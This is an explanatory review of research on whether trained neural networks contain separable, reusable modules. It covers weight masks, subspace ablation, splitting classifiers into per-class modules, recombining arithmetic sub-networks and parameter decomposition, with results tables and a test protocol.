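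They studied weights rather than neurons because two functions can share a neuron that only passes signals along, while separate weights do the computing for each.

In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers and return the last two digits, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two masks overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between. This overlap is hard to interpret because multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every weight that addition did, the shared weights would make up only 1/3.8, or 26%, of all the weights in use. Csordás and colleagues therefore relied mainly on changes in accuracy.

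In another test, networks had to compute two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, each with its own inputs and outputs. A network that reused its weights would learn addition once and apply it to both sums. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, after the researchers removed the weights for one sum.

| Weights removed | Feedforward: *a* + *b* | Feedforward: *c* + *d* | LSTM: *a* + *b* | LSTM: *c* + *d* |
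|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Assuming an initial accuracy of 100%, the double dissociation index would be about 0.71 for the feedforward network and 0.97 for the LSTM. By that measure the LSTM is almost perfectly modular, but it has learned addition twice, once in each module. This duplication defeats the goal of reusable parts, although it would let a designer repair one sum without affecting the other.

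Csordás and colleagues also trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were arranged. A new first layer would have been enough for each task, but while the network had free capacity, the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights. The researchers suggest that routing data to an existing module is difficult in ordinary networks because the same weights have to both move the data and transform it.

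In image classifiers, some weights were needed for only one class, even though classes supposedly share features. Removing one class's weights sharply reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the networks tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

In another experiment, on combinatorial generalisation, researchers trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves, with all combinations in the training data. They then trained a mask on commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping. A network that applied one general rule for "twice" to every verb should have needed those weights for these commands too, so at least some of them served particular combinations.

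The masked random networks show that a mask can give a network a new ability. If that had happened here, it would undermine all these results, so Csordás and colleagues masked only the early or only the late layers and left the original weights in the rest. If the mask had created a new way of computing, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy dropped only a little in every case except a very large feedforward network on the two sums, and a smaller version of that network behaved like the others. The masks were also stable, since two masks trained separately for the same pair of image classes shared about 93% of the weights that either used.

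### Neurons, rotated subspaces and bounded linear maps

Saha and colleagues look for modules that may spread over all the neurons. They multiply the network's activity *h* by a matrix *T* and divide the result into three parts, one for each of two tasks and a residual for everything else. Their three definitions of a module differ in what *T* may do:

| Level | What *T* may do | Two readings that it can separate |
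|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | Reorder the neurons | *h*₁ and *h*₂ |
| Rotated subspaces | Turn the axes, keeping them at right angles | *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₁ − *h*₂ |
| Subspaces under a bounded linear map | Also stretch and tilt the axes, up to a limit | *h*₁ and *h*₁ + *h*₂ |

The last pair needs a tilted axis because both tasks depend on the first neuron. Suppose *h* = (5, 1), task 1 reads *h*₁, which is 5, and task 2 reads the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂, which is 6. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves (0, 1), which also changes task 2's reading, from 6 to 1. If the two readings serve as coordinates instead, an engineer can set the first to zero and hold the second at 6. The activity becomes (0, 6), and only task 1 is affected.

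The limit on stretching applies to the map's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. Without this limit, a map could separate almost anything. If task 2 instead read *h*₁ + 0.001*h*₂, its reading would be 5.001, nearly the same as task 1's. Removing the first reading while keeping the second would require *h*₂ = 5,001, which the network never reaches on its own.

For recurrent networks, the researchers trained *T* so that each task's part of the activity was enough to predict that task's correct answers. They saved the version of *T* that did best on a rough ablation score, then ran the network on 500 new trials per task. At every time step, they set one part to zero, converted the rest back into neuron activity, and let the network continue.

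In tanh networks, the index rose from 0.00 for sets of neurons to 0.37 for rotated subspaces and 0.47 under a bounded linear map. These results come from a single pair of unrelated tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Saha and colleagues also tried two pairs that do share a computation. The table shows the best result for each pair across every subspace size and stretching limit.

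| Pair of tasks | Softplus neurons | Tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Same comparison, once with a delay | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Same comparison, once with input to ignore | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The failures to separate tasks are reassuring, because the method should not separate tasks that use the same mechanisms. They also limit the claim in the paper's title, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. These results cover three of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven tasks.

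A second experiment used ten tanh networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to judge whichever one a cue indicated. Neither sets of neurons nor rotated subspaces separated the two judgements, but a linear map did:

| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
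| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. A perfect separation that reduced each judgement to guessing would score only 0.37, because guessing is right 50% of the time. Indices from tasks with different starting accuracies or different chances of guessing right are therefore not comparable. The last row shows that both judgements also depend on activity that belongs to neither module.

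The same networks show why researchers should not rely on what they can read from the activity to judge which directions in it a network uses. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, accounting for 77% of its variance, and another did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks did not depend on it to use that information.

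### The vision and language results rest on retrieval

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, also "dissociate under subspace ablation". But according to their methods, they removed subspaces only in the recurrent networks. They evaluated the vision and language models by retrieval, and report no test of which abilities those models lose when a subspace is removed.

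For vision, they rendered 100 scenes in each of 100 painting styles. They trained *T* to bring images of the same scene together in a content subspace and images in the same style together in a style subspace. For each test image, they then found the 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The table gives the results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer. A value of 5 under "same scene" means that images of the same scene were five times as common among the neighbours in the content subspace as among those in the style subspace.

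| Level | Same scene | Same style |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Rotated subspaces | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Linear map | 5.3 | 16.1 |

Most of the other vision models followed the same pattern, but in the ResNets, style retrieval was weak at every level. For language models, the researchers used paraphrases, which keep the meaning, and sentences that share a grammatical template but use different words. In models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, rotations and linear maps again separated meaning from grammatical form far better than sets of neurons did.

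This is good evidence that a linear map can separate the information. It is not a double dissociation, because the models may not use the subspaces as the map suggests, just as the recurrent networks did not depend on the single directions for motion and colour. Saha and colleagues identify the missing experiment, which is to remove the content subspace and check whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

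### When the search creates the modules

A flexible search has many chances to succeed by accident. For example, there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 15 neurons out of 256. A rotation of 256 axes has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and a general 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536.

Testing on new trials rules out most accidental fits. But a map can still pass by forcing the network into states it never normally reaches, and removing one part may do about as much damage as removing any other. The study that removed the busiest experts from a language model, for example, didn't compare this with removing random experts.

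Saha and colleagues ran several controls to address this worry. For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, they tried 100 random maps that stretched by exactly the same amounts as the learned map. They also repeated the search five times with the correct answers shuffled.

| Map | Average DDI |
|---|---|
| Learned from the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
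| Learned from shuffled answers | 0.010 |

Shuffling the content and style labels in the vision experiment had a similar effect, with ratios close to 1 at all three levels. In another control, the researchers tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, which can't be independent of each other. The method failed, as it should, although it separated content from style in the same images.

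Together these controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone explains the results for motion and colour. The evidence for the index of 0.47 is a little weaker because the random maps and shuffled answers were not tried on those networks. It rests mainly on the failure of the related pairs. In the vision experiments, some maps had condition numbers around 10,000, so the limit on stretching was loose there. The separation appeared over a wide range of condition numbers, but only an ablation could show whether the more extreme maps correspond to anything the models use.

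### A short test protocol

1. Before the search, write down the two abilities, the kind of module (neurons, weights, rotated subspaces or a linear map), and how large a loss counts as harm.
2. If the claim is about connections, compare the clustering score with those of 100 networks whose weights are shuffled within each layer. If the arrangement makes no difference, the real network has about a 1% chance of beating all 100.
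3. If the claim is about function, find the candidate parts on one set of data and fix them before using any other.
4. On new data, remove each part in turn and measure both abilities, along with basic ones such as following the answer format. Then run each part alone to look for duplicates.
5. Remove random parts of the same size and similar activity, and for linear maps the same stretching, to see how much damage any removal does.
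6. Repeat the whole search with shuffled answers, on an untrained network, and on two abilities that must overlap. It should fail each time.
7. Run the search on two separately trained networks placed side by side as one. If it can't find that division, a negative result elsewhere means little.
8. Repeat the test on several training runs, and report the accuracies before and after each removal as well as the index. If several kinds of module pass, give the result for the most restrictive one first, since a set of neurons is easier to find again and remove than a direction that runs through all of them.

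## Splitting a trained network into reusable parts

A mask that picks out the weights a trained network needs for one task is useful as a test, but it could also provide a reusable part. If engineers can find the weights that recognise the digit 5, they may be able to remove them, use them in another network or replace them with better ones. Without such parts, changing any piece of a network's behaviour usually means retraining the whole network, according to *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), an overview of one laboratory's work on the idea.

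Splitting a trained network involves choosing the sub-tasks, finding the parameters each one needs, copying those parameters into separate modules, joining the modules, and comparing the result with the original network. Classifiers are the usual starting point because each class provides an obvious sub-task.

### One module per class

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) split 16 small classifiers into ten modules each. The classifiers had one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons each and recognised handwritten digits, the letters A to J, Japanese characters or items of clothing.

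To make a module for the digit 5, the method runs training images of fives through the network and removes the connections of neurons that output zero. It stops when only 10% of the connections to the output layer are left. The remaining network classifies every image as a 5, because it has lost the connections it needs to recognise other digits. Pan and Rajan compare this to deleting a condition from a program, so that one branch always runs. To fix this, the method runs images of other digits through the network and restores the connections that matter most for recognising them. Finally, it merges the nine other outputs into a single "not 5" output by averaging their weights.

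To rebuild the original classifier, engineers run all ten modules on each image. If exactly one module gives a positive output, they predict its class. Otherwise, they predict the class of the module with the highest confidence score.

The restoring step largely determines how separate the modules are. In one variant, the images of other digits were processed first, so parts restored in that step could then be removed when the images of fives were processed. In 14 of the 16 networks, the modules then had almost nothing in common, with an average Jaccard similarity between 0.01 and 0.14. But the rebuilt classifiers averaged only 22.93% accuracy. In the final version, the similarity was between 0.40 and 0.75, and accuracy fell by an average of only 0.01 points. One letter network raised that average considerably by gaining 3.45 points, while two of the digit networks lost 1.57 and 2.14 points.

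Pan and Rajan also took pairs of modules from the same network and used them to tell two classes apart. On average, the pairs did as well as or slightly better than new networks trained on just those two classes. But the pair for T-shirts and shirts was only 52.4% accurate, barely better than guessing, while a new network reached 84.7%. A module that can separate shirts from most other clothes may still fail at the hardest comparison.

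### Image networks with shared weights

The same method doesn't work on convolutional layers, because each weight is used at every position in the image, so removing it for one position removes it for all. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan instead recorded which output positions stay inactive for each class and switched those off. The table shows the accuracy of nine ResNets before splitting and after their modules were put back together.

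| Dataset | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% → 87.0% | 85.3% → 78.6% | 86.7% → 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.3% → 45.6% | 44.5% → 41.2% | 45.7% → 44.9% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 33.2% → 32.6% | 31.8% → 31.5% | 32.1% → 31.0% |

The average loss is 1.77 points. However, the modules are fairly large, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.63 to the whole network. If each of ten modules keeps that share of the network, running all ten takes about six times as much computation as running the original.

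Pairs of modules from the same dataset beat newly trained two-class networks by an average of 2.5 points. Pairs with one module from CIFAR-10 and one from CIFAR-100 did 12.06 points worse than new networks. This is understandable, since a module from one dataset never had to reject classes from the other. Repeating the restoring step with images of the unfamiliar class reduced the gap to 7.63 points.

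For the exchange test, Pan and Rajan took the CIFAR-10 network that had lost the most accuracy when split and replaced one module at a time with its counterpart from a better network. Without retraining, accuracy rose from 78.6% to between 79.2% and 80.9%, still below the 85.3% the network had before splitting.

Reusing modules caused an estimated 24 times less carbon emission than training a new network, and replacing them about 42 times less. These figures exclude the emissions from splitting the network. Splitting caused little emission for CIFAR-10 but about 33 times as much for the 200 ImageNet classes, where it reduces total emissions only if engineers reuse the modules many times.

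### Training a network so that it splits well

Training a network only for accuracy does not encourage it to keep its classes apart. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) therefore adds two terms to the loss of a convolutional network. One rewards cohesion, meaning that the parts of a module work together, and the other penalises coupling between modules. Software engineers have long used cohesion and coupling to judge how well a program is divided. The method did better than splitting the network after training, and it took 108 minutes to train and split the network, half as long as the earlier approach.

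Methods of this kind often learn a mask for each module. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) argues that masks can leave the fully connected layers untouched. Every module then gets a complete copy of those layers, which makes it impossible to tell what their weights contribute to each class. The paper's method, MODA, instead shapes the neurons' activations during training.

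Testing a module on every class shows whether it recognises only its own. In *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021), the module for class 0 scored 98.48% on a balanced test for its own class and between 44% and 46% on the tests for the other nine. A perfectly selective module should score below 50% on those other tests. Suppose half the images in a test show class 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine classes. A perfectly selective class 0 module wrongly rejects all the class 1 images. It also wrongly accepts the class 0 images, which make up one ninth of the rest, so it scores ½ × 8/9, or 44.4%.

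### Equal accuracy, different answers

All these studies judge a split mainly by its accuracy on test data. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that this can hide large changes in behaviour. Suppose a network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test images, and the version rebuilt from its modules misclassifies a different 50. Both are 95% accurate, yet they disagree on 100 images. Such disagreements are most likely near a decision boundary, where a small change in the input changes the predicted class. If all 100 are among the 200 images closest to a boundary, the two versions disagree on half of those 200.

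Lee and colleagues propose a contract with three conditions. *S*ₖ is the set of units, such as neurons, that module *k* uses, and *S* is the set of all units in the original network.

- Near the boundaries, the rebuilt network disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
- For any two modules, the Jaccard similarity of *S*ᵢ and *S*ⱼ is at most γ, so they don't overlap too much.
- For every module, |*S*ₖ| / |*S*| ≤ 1 − η, so it is clearly smaller than the whole.

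The first condition prevents ten random pieces of the network from counting as a perfect split, and the last two prevent ten complete copies from counting as one.

The experiments set ε at 0.1, γ at 0.5 and η at 0.3. Measuring the distance to a boundary directly is impractical, so the researchers use the gap between the network's highest and second-highest class scores. They count the 20% of inputs with the smallest gaps as near a boundary. This is a reasonable substitute, but a small gap doesn't guarantee that a small change to the input would change the predicted class.

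Most of Pan and Rajan's first networks would probably violate this contract, because in 11 of the 16 even the average overlap between modules was above 0.5. The comparison is rough because Pan and Rajan compared individual weights, while Lee and colleagues compare whole neurons.

### One pass in four

Lee and colleagues built a system called SAVED to look for a split that meets the contract. It starts with one copy of the network per class. It then creates inputs very close to the boundaries by altering an example until its class changes, then repeatedly halving the distance between the original and altered versions. It uses these inputs and the ordinary data to learn a mask for each class that removes half of the neurons and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

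The researchers tried this on BERT-small, a small language model, with two tasks, sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and sorting news into four (AG News). They also compared SAVED with Wanda, a standard method for removing unimportant weights.

| Task and method | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Meets the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, SAVED | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
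| AG News, SAVED | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.99 | No |
| DBPedia-14, SAVED with masks that start from the largest weights | 12.7% | 0.92 | No |

Wanda applied to single weights agrees best with the original, but only because it keeps nearly the same weights for every class. SAVED fails in much the same way if its masks start from the network's largest weights (last row), since these tend to serve all the classes.

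The AG News result shows that a test on all inputs can understate disagreement near a boundary. If the two versions disagree on 21.3% of the 20% of inputs nearest a boundary, and on no others, they disagree on only about 4% of all inputs, and accuracy may drop by less than that.

Even after the successful split, a module may not be reliable when reused alone, because the contract applies to all 14 modules together and the others can make up for a weak one. Tested singly, the best module disagreed with the original network on 1.7% of inputs near a boundary and the worst on 50.7%. An engineer who reused only the worst module would get very different behavior from the original network's on that class.

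SAVED failed on CIFAR-10 with two image networks, ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small. The parts it found were small and distinct enough, but their outputs differed from the original network's too often near the boundaries. Masking individual weights could make the parts match the original outputs, at least for DeiT, but then the parts overlapped almost completely.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models of this kind can be split but vision models are hard to split, probably because image classes share more features. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, with only two language tasks and one image dataset tested. BERT-small passed on one language task and failed on the other, so the task matters as well as the architecture. The two failures on the image dataset, like the one in language, show only that SAVED found no acceptable split, and another search might find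 one.

### Recombining parts for arithmetic

The modules described so far each recognise a class. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) extracted parts with different functions and connected them in a new order.

They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five calculations at once: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). The numbers *a* and *b* each have seven binary digits, and the network returns the last seven binary digits of each result. The training loss includes a penalty equal to *l* times the average absolute value of the weights. This penalty pushes small weights toward zero as hard as large ones, so many end up at or near zero. A penalty on the squared weights hardly affects small weights, and it led to larger and less accurate parts.

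To find the part for one calculation, Shi and colleagues set each of the network's 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured how much the answer changed. In each layer, they kept the quarter of weights with the largest effect, leaving out any with almost no effect. They then connected the parts in two ways to compute *a*(*a* + *b*), without retraining:

- The addition part computes *a* + *b*, and the multiplication part multiplies the result by *a*.
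- The squaring part computes *a*² and the multiplication part computes *ab*, and the addition part adds the two.

For *a* = 12 and *b* = 5, the first route gives 17 × 12 = 204. Keeping only the lowest seven binary digits subtracts 128, which leaves 76. The second route reduces 144 to 16 in the same way, then adds 60, which also gives 76.

The researchers tried four penalty strengths, with 30 networks for each. At strengths of 5 and 10, both routes were at least as accurate as the full network's own answer for *a*(*a* + *b*). Recombination also worked without a penalty, but the parts were much larger, containing up to a quarter of the weights. The smallest part extracted for *a*(*a* + *b*) itself held 1.1% of the weights. The first route was slightly more accurate than the second at every strength, perhaps because it uses two parts instead of three.

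The penalty also made the weights more specialised, mostly in the deeper layers. On a scale where 1 means that each weight matters for only one calculation, the weights leading into the last hidden layer scored as follows:

| Penalty strength | Specialisation score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.883 |
| 10 | 0.874 |

The earliest weights stayed much more general, which makes sense if all five calculations need to read the same inputs.

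Matching the full network is a modest result, partly because the full network can itself be inaccurate. Accuracy here is the share of correct binary digits, and the weakest full network got 78.2% of them right on *a*(*a* + *b*). If errors in the seven digits were independent, it would get the whole number right only 18% of the time. The parts also fit together easily because the task requires each one to take and return binary numbers, and the researchers rounded each intermediate result to zeros and ones before passing it on. Parts that exchange hidden activity would have no such shared format.

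Engineers who know in advance which parts they want can also train a separate network for each. In a shorter experiment, five separate networks got 86.8% of the digits right on average, compared with 76.4% for one network trained on all five calculations. By a rough count, training the five networks took almost five times as much computation.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Every method so far decides which neurons or weights to keep, and someone has to name the sub-tasks first. Parameter decomposition does neither. It writes all the weights of a trained network as a sum of components and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few of them. For a small weight matrix, with a semicolon between its rows, such a sum might be

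[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

For the input (1, 1), the whole matrix and the first component both return (4, 4), while the second component returns (0, 0). For the input (1, −1), the second component alone returns the full answer of (2, −2). The matrix therefore has two separate parts, but no mask on its weights could isolate them, because both components contribute to all four numbers. Saha and colleagues ran into the same problem when they looked for modules made of whole neurons. A component can also include weights from several layers, so dividing the network by layer would miss it too.

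Any matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so finding components that add up to a network's weights doesn't show that they are meaningful parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Braun and colleagues, introduced a method that also requires the components to be simple and few of them to be active at once. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains, the method runs an input through the network, estimates which components mattered most, and runs the input again using only the sum of those components. Training adjusts the components until the second run gives the same output as the original network, while all the components together still add up to the original weights. To keep each component simple, the method favours low-rank matrices, like those in a LoRA adapter.

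*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, has the same aims but tests the components by removing unneeded ones at random. Removing several at once can expose duplicate mechanisms, which removing one at a time would miss.

The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), called VPD, first splits each weight matrix into the simplest possible pieces, of rank one, like the two in the example. It then groups pieces that the network tends to need at the same time. To decide how far to group them, it asks which grouping gives the shortest description of what the network does. In simplified form, the cost of describing the computation for one input is

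Σ (log₂ *k* + α*r*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the active groups, *k* is the total number of groups and *r*ᵢ is the rank of group *i*. The first term is the number of bits needed to say which group is active. The second, weighted by α, reflects how complicated the group is.

Suppose there are 16 pieces, and two of them are always active together. Keeping them separate takes 2 × (4 + α) = 8 + 2α bits. Merging them leaves 15 groups and takes 3.9 + 2α bits, which saves about 4 bits. If the two pieces are never active together, each takes 4 + α bits when it is needed, while the merged group would take 3.9 + 2α, so merging is worse unless α is below about 0.1. At α = 0, complexity adds no bits and everything merges back into the original network. The number of modules therefore depends partly on α, which the researcher chooses.

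The two 2025 papers tested their methods on toy networks. Researchers have since applied VPD to language models, including one trained on SimpleStories, a collection of short, simple texts, but these models are still far smaller than the ones people use every day.

This work is meant to explain how a network computes its answers. Reusing the components is harder because each one reads and writes directions in the hidden activity of one particular network. Moving a component to a separately trained network would raise the same interface problem as swapping the engineers' size modules.
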